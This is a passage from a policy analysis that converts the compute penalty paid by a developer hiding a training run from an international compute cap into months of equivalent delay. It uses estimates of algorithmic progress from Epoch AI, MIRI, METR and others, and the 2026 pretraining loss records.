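An evader with a penalty of 3 could start at once and let the run take three times as long. Whether this beats waiting depends on how long the open run would have taken. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the longest run that is worth doing for a developer with a deadline. Starting earlier leaves more time to train, while starting later gives access to better methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate *r* and stay fixed once the run has begun, a run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *D* produces effective compute in proportion to

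e^(rS) × (D − S).

Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives r × (D − S) = 1. The best length is therefore

T = 1/r,

where *r* is the sum of the continuous growth rates of everything that improves while the developer waits. A yearly growth factor of *g* is a continuous rate of ln *g*. For an evader with fixed chips only the methods improve, so *T* is 12 / ln *g* months, or 10.9 months at *g* = 3 and 5.2 months at *g* = 10. A longer run loses to one that starts later with better methods.

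Sevilla and colleagues got a limit of 3.6 years when only hardware improved, 1.2 years when algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months when budgets also grew. They took their rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition and considered it conservative. In an analysis added in May 2026, the 6.5-month limit rises to 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run. Epoch AI's later update gives 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2, if algorithms improve threefold and hardware 1.35-fold a year.

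The limit and the equivalent delay are closely related. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, studied when to buy a computer for a long calculation if the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take *N* months if started now, with *N* longer than *T*, finishes soonest after

T × (1 + ln(N/T)) months,

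including the wait. Multiplying the job by *M* adds T × ln M months. With *T* = 12 / ln *g*, that is exactly the equivalent delay.

Suppose *g* = 3 and an open run takes the full 10.9 months. With a penalty of 3, an evader who starts immediately finishes after 33 months. An evader who waits 12 months for better methods and then trains for 10.9 months finishes after 23, ten months sooner.

The formula overstates the delay for an evader whose open runs would have been short, as long as the longer run stays hidden. If the open run takes three months, a penalty of 3 stretches it to nine, which is still under the limit. The evader should then start at once, and finishes six months after the open developer, half the equivalent delay. With a penalty of 10, starting at once would take 30 months, whereas waiting 11 months and then training for 11 takes 22. That is 19 months later than the open run,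 compared with an equivalent delay of 25. The overstatement is shrinking as frontier runs get longer. Epoch AI found that their training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027.

The same calculation applies to the strictest design so far, the network cap under which Scher and Thiergart expect a three-month run to take 25 years. At *g* = 3, an evader's best plan is to wait three years and then train for 11 months, which takes just under four years in total instead of 25. This assumes that methods keep improving at that rate and that nobody tightens the cap in the meantime.

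## Three views of what the figure in months shows

At *g* = 3, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to a delay of 12 months, but a government can't tell from the formula whether a 12-month delay is worth having. Existing research supports three answers. The most pessimistic is that such delays end before they do much good. A more optimistic answer is that penalties hold an evader back for longer than the formula suggests. A sceptic would accept the penalty as a measurement but reject the number of months.

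Hardly anyone has written about equivalent delay directly, so these views are mostly inferred from researchers' arguments about compute limits and algorithmic progress. The views don't belong to rival camps, since much of the case for both the pessimistic and the optimistic view comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

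### Penalties buy only months

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in future will still be able to. Barnett assumes a regime that bans training runs above a compute threshold, moves large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and leaves small clusters alone. As algorithms improve, the compute needed to train a dangerous model drops below the threshold, so the threshold has to fall. Later, someone could train the model on a small, unmonitored cluster. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

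*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the regime that Barnett has in mind. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and forbids clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that at *g* = 3 the cluster size that inspectors need to monitor shrinks threefold every year.

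Suppose a government wants to prevent a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, and sets the limit at 10²⁴ to leave a tenfold margin. The table shows what happens at *g* = 3 if the limit stays the same. It assumes each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, as in the Llama example from Scher and Thiergart.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
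| 0 | 10²⁵ | 50 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 22 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 months |

After 25 months, a developer can train a model with that capability without exceeding the limit. To keep the tenfold margin, the government would have to cut the limit threefold every year. In a little over four years, the limit would reach 10²² FLOP, below which the draft agreement requires neither approval nor monitoring.

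A better verification design can't extend those 25 months, because a compute penalty affects only runs that the developer has to hide. The formula converts a penalty of 100 into 50 months. But if the limit stays fixed with a tenfold margin, the developer can stop hiding after 25 months, so a penalty of 100 delays the capability no longer than a penalty of 10 does. Only lowering the limit can add further delay.

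The EU's AI Act provides for this by telling the Commission to amend its threshold in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that these improvements also give regulators a reason not to lower it. As more developers become able to train capable models, a lower threshold would bring start-ups and academics under rules meant for the largest companies, and regulators would have more developers to oversee. They also argue that algorithmic progress sets only the maximum speed at which a threshold needs to fall. If society gets better at coping with models of a given capability, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

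Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which falling costs let more developers reach a given performance. This makes matters worse because there may be many evaders. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 3.8-fold fall each year, partly because chips got cheaper, and at that rate falling costs cancel a threefold increase in ten months. The penalty therefore delays each evader by ten months but doesn't stop it from reaching the same performance.

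Progress may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at *g* = 3. Another invention of that size would cancel a penalty of 3 at once.

Barnett's most serious point is that the failure at the end of the delay may be permanent. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A government that gains a 12-month delay and then loses control of a dangerous model can't recover by improving its verification afterward.

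This is a strong argument against relying on penalties alone, but Barnett doesn't use it against monitoring. *The Closing Window* recommends developing monitoring further, and concludes that governments would probably also need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

A few months can be valuable too. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to developers with fewer resources. Governments can use this period to prepare defences, and Heim and Pilz think it is sometimes rational for governments to extend it by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute. A 12-month delay is much more valuable if a defence takes nine months to build than if none can be built.

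### Penalties are worth more than the formula suggests

Pilz and colleagues don't discuss evasion, but their work also supports a more optimistic reading. The performance effect keeps the developers with the most compute ahead as methods improve, so an evader stays behind an open developer with the same chips.

If the open developer is supervised, this lead has two uses. Regulators are likely to see a new dangerous capability in its models first, while they still have time to prepare for the evader's version. The developer's stronger model can also help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before a weaker model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues caution that a stronger model won't help with defence in every field. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one.

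How much the lead matters depends on how strongly compute determines capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of frontier models' performance to training scale. The share that scale explains rose from 77% to 88% over the period studied, although it fell from 75% to 73% in another comparison. If those figures are right, an evader can't easily make up for missing compute with methods that others lack.

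Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the advantage fades anyway. Because each further increase in compute improves a model less than the one before, they expect developers with small budgets to approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' compute grows exponentially faster. The corrected Chinchilla curve shows how this could happen. A run with a third of an open run's compute has a loss 0.07 higher if the open run takes 10²² FLOP, but only 0.014 higher if it takes 10²⁶ FLOP. In both cases the penalty is 3 and the lag at *g* = 3 is 12 months, but the two models are harder to tell apart at the larger scale.

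Whether a follower catches up depends on how the gap is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares frontier models with low-budget ones on the length of the tasks they can complete and on their success rates at tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a follower that keeps improving must eventually close the gap on tasks of a fixed length. The gap in task length need not close, because task length has no ceiling. The performance effect is therefore more reassuring about open-ended competition, such as cyber attack and defence, than about a danger that arises once a model reaches a fixed level of capability.

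The other optimistic argument concerns *g*. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training, because otherwise models trained under the limit would keep getting more capable. They think verification is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. The agreement is supposed to stop algorithmic progress, but Rahman, also at MIRI, assumes it would only slow progress. After corresponding with the agreement's designers, Rahman uses software growth of 50% a year, or *g* = 1.5.

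At that rate, every equivalent delay is 2.7 times as long as at *g* = 3. A penalty of 1.3 is equivalent to a delay of nearly 8 months instead of 3, a penalty of 3 to about 32 months instead of 12, and a penalty of 10 to more than five and a half years. The change is even larger when the evader's compute is growing too. Rahman assumes that under the agreement chip performance per dollar would improve by 6% a year and investment would grow by 3%, compared with 37% and 250% at present. With all three growth rates included, the delay from a penalty of 3 rises from 5 months to 27.

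But the 32 months don't apply to every evader. When methods improve slowly, an evader gains less by waiting for better ones and has more reason to start immediately and train for longer. At *g* = 1.5, a run on fixed chips is worth continuing for up to 30 months. With a penalty of 3, an evader whose open run would take three months finishes six months late, the same as at *g* = 3. If the open run would take a year, the evader finishes 23 months late. Slower progress therefore adds little delay for an evader who already has plenty of chips, although a longer run gives inspectors more time to find it. Slower progress adds much more delay for an evader whose chips could barely manage the open run.

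The rate of 1.5 is also an assumption about the world as a whole. An evader who ignores the limit on training may also ignore the ban on research, and would then progress at whatever rate its own researchers could sustain. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few. But Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

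The two optimistic arguments are hard to combine, because restricting research also slows the supervised developers whose lead makes the performance effect useful. A government therefore can't count on both a steadily improving leader and a very low *g*.

### Penalties can be measured and months can't

In the Epoch AI essay on AI software, Anson Ho declines to state any particular rate of progress, such as "3× per year," with confidence. Across the studies Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Progress would take eleven and a half years to offset a threefold penalty at the low end of that range, and a little over two months at the high end. Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, but Ho adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

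Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that three well-known estimates measure three different things, even though they imply similar rates of progress, with the compute or cost required halving every eight, six, and seven and a half months.

The eight-month figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI study of training. Byrnes, relying on later work by Gundlach and others, attributes much of it to two changes that help more in larger runs: the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and the better division of compute between model size and data that the Chinchilla study recommended. In Byrnes's illustration, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Even if nobody had improved the algorithm between those years, Epoch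 AI's method would have recorded a tenfold gain, because the runs had grown. An evader whose runs can't grow wouldn't get that gain.

The six-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is now about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is growth in hardware counted as better algorithms. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their rated speed. It buys more chips, the network can't keep up and the speed drops to 40%, and its engineers then work out how to get back to 60%. Someone could record that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, though the lasting change is that the company has more chips. An evader with a fixed set of chips would not make this gain, because its speed would not have dropped first.

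The remaining estimate, roughly 3× a year, is for the cost of using models. Byrnes thinks it is probably correct but mostly reflects distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. It doesn't measure how quickly the compute needed to train a frontier model falls.

Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer, has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would take 50 months to offset a penalty of 3.

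Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware and 8× from better data. The split is only a rough guess, but it shows how much the delay depends on which improvements an evader can use:

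| Improvements available to the evader | Gain over seven years | Delay for a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 57 months |
| Learning algorithms and software fitted to the hardware | 12.5× | 37 months |
| Both of these and better data | 100× | 20 months |
| All of these and cheaper hardware | 600× | 14 months |

A single published rate doesn't show how the delay varies between evaders. An evader with fixed chips and good data would face a delay of about 20 months. For one that couldn't obtain data of the same quality, the delay would be between 20 and 37 months.

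Byrnes has no experience of training language models and invited corrections. One commenter listed many recent techniques that Gundlach and others had not tested, and Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10× after feedback. Another commenter doubted the criticism of Epoch AI's method, because its data include models from different years trained with various amounts of compute, which should in principle separate the effects of time and scale. The commenter agreed that in practice scale has grown over time and the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that Epoch AI had made no mistake, but that readers could easily misunderstand the result.

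If Ho's and Byrnes's doubts are justified, a verifier should report the compute penalty and treat any conversion to months with suspicion, though neither of them mentions verification. An engineer can estimate *M* by running the same training job with and without the restriction, but can't estimate *g* with a comparable experiment, because *g* depends on what thousands of researchers will discover over the next few years and how much of it the evader can learn and use.

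This is a good reason to quote a range of months instead of a single figure, and the range can still be useful. Across Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year, a penalty of 1.3 lasts between 0.8 and 4.5 months, and a penalty of 10 lasts between 7 and 40 months. These ranges don't overlap, and a government that needs at least six months can reject the design with a penalty of 1.3 without a better estimate of *g* than Ho's. For a penalty of 3, the range is 3.4 to 19 months, so the government can't tell whether the design is good enough. *M* is also uncertain, especially where it depends on a scaling curve or on training methods that are still improving.

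### Where the views part

The disagreement depends on four questions. The first is how fast algorithms improve. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, a penalty of 3 lasts less than six months, and the pessimists are right about all but the strictest designs. At Rahman's 1.5× a year, it lasts nearly three years. Both estimates could be right, since Ho's describes the world as it is and Rahman's describes a world under an agreement. An evader's own rate might match neither.

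The views also depend on whether algorithmic progress is equally fast for training runs of every size. If much of the measured progress appears only as runs grow, as Byrnes argues, a regime that keeps an evader's runs small also keeps the evader's *g* low. Pessimists who fear dangerous training on a handful of chips assume instead that small runs will keep benefiting as much as large ones have.

The optimists also hope that an evader's penalty would hold back its experiments as well as its final training run, and that limits on everyone's compute would reduce *g*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) casts doubt on the second hope. It suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

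All three views use a single value of *M* for the whole development programme, but a programme includes small experiments, the generation of training data and reinforcement learning as well as the largest training run. Hiding might triple the compute needed for the largest run without adding any to an experiment that fits on 16 chips. The evader would then lose almost the full factor of 3 if most of its compute went into the largest run, but much less if most went into experiments.

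## How fast algorithmic progress is, and for whom

The main published estimates of the progress rate *g* range from about 1.7× to 60× a year. Offsetting a penalty of 3 takes 25 months of progress at the lowest rate and just over three months at the highest. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of model, and some count only pretraining while others count all the training a model gets. Even an accurate estimate may not apply to a particular evader, who may lack the methods and data that produced the measured progress.

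### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method tracks the least compute that reaches a fixed capability. A researcher picks a level, such as a score on a test, lists the models that reached it, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. The slope of a line through these models, on a chart of compute (on a logarithmic scale) against release date, gives the rate. If the least compute fell from 10²⁵ FLOP in one January to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the next, *g* is 4.

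Anson Ho warns in an Epoch AI essay on AI software that such lines are usually fitted to only a handful of models, so two models released close together can produce an absurd rate. If the second comes out three months after the first and needs a thirteenth of the compute, the slope is 13⁴, or nearly 30,000× a year. Ho has seen results of that size, and one of 5¹², or over 200 million× a year.

The other method fits a formula to all the models at once, including those that set no record. A simple version is

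score = a × log₁₀ C + b × t + constant,

where *C* is training compute and *t* is the release date in years. At fixed compute, one year of better methods adds *b* points. Multiplying the compute by 10^(b/a) would add the same number, so g = 10^(b/a). If ten times the compute adds 10 points and a year adds 5, *g* is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The fit makes use of more data than a line through a few record-holders, but a wrong formula gives a wrong rate.

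Both methods require data on each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. They also require a measure of capability that stays useful for many years, but most benchmarks don't last that long because new models soon get nearly everything right.

### The estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, made the best-known early estimate in 2020, using the first method. Their fixed level was the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match it, so the requirement halved about every 16 months (*g* = 1.7). The estimate tracks only one level of accuracy on one image test, a level well below the state of the art by 2019, and it is weak evidence about language models.

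In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a variant of the Chinchilla formula in which a parameter or a token counts for more the later the model was trained. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over that interval, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a delay of 8 to 22 months. The data cover only pretraining and end before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

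*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and others, combines many benchmarks into one scale that stays useful after individual tests wear out. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B place both models on the same scale. The scale doesn't depend on training compute, so the researchers could then compare how much compute was needed to reach a given capability at different dates. The resulting rates of progress were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The method doesn't correct for developers tuning their models to the tests, and it still depends on outsiders' estimates of training compute.

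The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used Epoch AI's figures for training compute and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through record-holding models from 2023 to 2025. The average slope, with levels weighted by Scher's own judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×. The median slope from the same data was 16× a year, so the gap between the two figures only reflects how much weight each level gets.

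Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the rate, going from 16× to 60× a year shortens it by only about a third. Algorithmic progress offsets a 3× compute penalty in 4.8 months at 16× and 3.2 months at 60×. Scher's uncertainty about the coming year matters more. The forecast is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, which gives a delay of between 2.5 and 19 months for the same penalty.

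Ho's 2026 best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, it counts all training compute, including what developers use after pretraining. Ho supports it partly by comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. He uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's older models to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, which gives 2× to 5× a year. Over the five years between the two models, 2× a year compounds to 32×, and 5× a year to more than 3,000×.

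Over a longer period, 10× a year looks high. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, since the two models don't look very different. Better data probably explains much of it, and innovations that save more compute in larger runs may too. At 3× a year, the gain over six years would be about 700×.

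### Differences between developers

A formula with one date term assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected to this assumption in one of Ho's papers. Ho accepts that the assumption is false and calls the objection potentially devastating.

Suppose that a weak developer reaches some score in January 2025 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a stronger one reaches it a year later with 10²³. A line through the two results gives *g* = 10. If the stronger developer could have reached that score in January 2025 with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, its methods improved only threefold that year, and the rest of the tenfold drop comes from the difference between the developers. If the later model comes from the weaker developer, the line can underestimate progress instead. According to Ho, Whitfill's argument allows for growth as much as nine times slower than the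 paper's estimate. If that refers to the continuous rate, ln *g*, every delay becomes up to nine times as long, so a penalty estimated at one year could last nine years.

Differences between developers can be very large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a pretraining method more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. Magic, a small AI company, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. At *g* = 3, a factor of 50 equals three and a half years of progress. Treating the two models as successive points on one trend line would mistake this gap between developers for a fiftyfold improvement in methods within months.

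A verifier could avoid some of this bias by comparing models from the same developer. But developers rarely publish their models' training compute, and one developer's rate of progress may not apply to an evader elsewhere.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher's estimate concerns catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the benefit of better methods to a developer trying to surpass every existing model. Catch-up progress is much easier to observe because researchers can compare each new model with earlier ones at the same level, which don't exist at the frontier. Formulas like the one above assume that a year of better methods reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, so they treat the two rates as equal.

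The rates of catch-up and frontier progress probably aren't equal, because a follower can save compute by distilling a stronger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. That exclusion is reasonable when measuring catch-up progress, since someone else has already trained the stronger model, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

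A follower also knows what to aim for, so it can collect data for the tasks that demonstrate a capability and skip approaches that have failed. Ho mentions how quickly the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, with less training compute. Some of a follower's gains are real progress, and some come from tuning to benchmarks. Ho thinks this tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because the gains carry over to other tasks to some extent.

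The 3× and 60× estimates can't be read simply as the frontier and catch-up rates, because the 3× comes from an earlier period and excludes training after pretraining, which the 60× includes. Part of the gap may come from those differences, and part from noise in trend lines fitted to few points. The evidence supports a faster rate for catching up but doesn't show how much faster.

### What falling prices measure

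Prices are easier to find than figures for training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running benchmarks on current and older models, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that drop came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which many companies offer at competing prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year from better algorithms.

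If a verifier used the raw price trend as *g*, a penalty of 3 would seem to last between 5.7 and 8.2 months. The adjusted figure of 3× gives 12 months. The older estimate for training also gives 12 months, but the match is partly coincidence, because the adjusted figure applies to running finished models rather than training them.

A model can take less compute to use but more to train. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a model with 35 billion parameters can match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if it trains on 2.6 times as many tokens. Each token of its output takes half as much compute, so the price could fall by half, but training takes 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3 times as much compute. If the price did fall by half, a price index would show a twofold improvement, even though an evader with a fixed set of chips would need longer to train the smaller model.

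### The loss records of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines the loss as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

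Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in 2026. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. The lines meet in February 2026, where the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain reported begins. The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

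The break could be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this, though the change came two years before the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement explains the shape of the curve. According to the blog post, this is possible but unlikely, and OpenAI itself says the sample is small.

A stronger alternative explanation is that OpenAI released several years of improvements at once. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. The largest training runs take an estimated three to four months, so OpenAI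 had time for another run with more compute. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either trend line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by at least 0.15, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's rate before the break and about a quarter of its rate since.

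Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial test of gw's account. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different code, so only the slopes are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account, in which a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. But the account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all, so some of the acceleration may be common to the industry.

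### Why capability scores show no matching break

A sudden improvement in pretraining should be visible in model capabilities, but two indices that combine results from many tests show no break in trend in early 2026. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The other is METR's MCI, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

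In a METR note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark a model can write many tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use them. A company can therefore raise its benchmark scores while its loss stays flat, or lower its loss while gains from better use of tokens slow down. METR's hypothesis is that the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, so total progress could have been steady even though the loss did not fall steadily.

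The capability record does have a break, but it came earlier, with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, attributes the 2024 change to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off gain from training models to reason, at different times.

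On that reading, someone who follows only Anthropic sees progress double in speed in 2025, though the frontier as a whole didn't speed up again. This is another form of Whitfill's objection, since a change in which company leads can look like a change in the general rate. It also means an evader that has already adopted reasoning shouldn't expect the same jump again.

### Why a faster fall in loss is not a value of *g*

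Loss falls when developers improve their methods and also when they spend more compute. GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, had a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, according to oaoage, but o3 came out two months later with a loss of about 0.902, even though OpenAI's methods hadn't become worse. Loss can also stay flat while methods improve. A developer that finds a way to halve the compute for a given loss may use it to train a cheaper model with the same loss, and the improvement won't appear in the loss record. Raschka would like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which a verifier would need to separate the two effects.

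Even with the growth in compute known, the scaling curve has to convert a fall in loss into a change in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the curve L = E + kC^(−γ) implies that the loss falls each year by

γ × (L − E) × ln G.

The result depends heavily on the irreducible loss *E*, which would be different for OpenAI's code than for the text used for Chinchilla. The table uses METR's slope of 0.156 a year since February 2026, a current loss of 0.8 and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178. It assumes that OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute generally has.

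| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute per year | *g* | Delay for a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5.8× | 1.2× | 92 months |
| 0.5 | 19× | 3.7× | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 80× | 16× | 4.8 months |

The same measured slope fits almost any published estimate of *g*. If the compute grew tenfold instead, as it might after a long delay, *g* would be half as large in each row. In the first row, *g* would then fall below 1, meaning the methods had got worse, so either the assumed *E* or the exponent would have to be wrong.

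Before 2026, the loss was about 0.9 and fell by 0.022 a year. For those years, the formula gives growth in effective compute of only 1.2× to 1.5× a year, which is less than most estimates of the growth from better methods alone. One would expect this from a company that was not scaling up pretraining and was using its better methods for other purposes, such as cheaper models or better reasoning. A value of *g* from these records would in any case leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

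The record is still useful as a warning that delay estimates can be wrong in either direction. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, a delay calculated from the slower years before 2026 would be too long. If gw's explanation is right, a delay calculated from the 2026 slope would be too short.

### Choosing a rate for an evader

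The right rate depends on what the evader wants to build and which methods it can obtain. The catch-up rate applies to an evader that wants a capability others already have. Under a domestic rule that licenses some large runs, supervised companies keep producing stronger models, and some of what they learn spreads. A penalty of 3 delays this evader by 5.7 months at Ho's rate of 10× a year, or by 4.4 months at the 20× Scher expects.

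An evader that wants to go beyond every existing model has nobody to copy, so the relevant rate is that of frontier progress. Under a treaty that has stopped all the leading developers, this rate would apply only after the evader had caught up with what they had already built. The limit in MIRI's draft agreement is about a five-hundredth of the largest run on record, so an evader could spend years working on capabilities that were known before the treaty. It would progress at the faster rate for as long as it could still learn from the older models, and then slow down. Without a direct measurement, 3× is a reasonable starting point for the slower rate.

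Secrecy can lower the rate further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and explains in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. An evader outside the leading companies can't count on having such information, but a state that has taken control of one of them would start with it.

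An evader that gets every new method late still has the same *g*, because its required compute falls just as fast. Its rate is lower only if some improvements never reach it. Suppose the leaders' methods improve tenfold a year, but only improvements worth a factor of 3 a year become known outside. The evader then needs 12 months instead of 5.7 to cancel a penalty of 3, and its methods fall another factor of 3.3 behind each year. Magic, a small company, found a large improvement over the published state of the art by itself, which is a reason not to rely on evaders progressing more slowly.

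A government that needs a minimum delay should test a design at the fastest rate the evader could plausibly reach, because a value of *g* that is too low makes the design look better than it is. For a penalty of 3, the main estimates give these delays:

| Progress rate | Basis of the estimate | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving every 16 months (1.7× a year) | Hernandez and Brown: image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 25 months |
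| 3× a year | Ho and colleagues: language model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 12 months |
| 10× a year | Ho's best guess in 2026: all training | 5.7 months |
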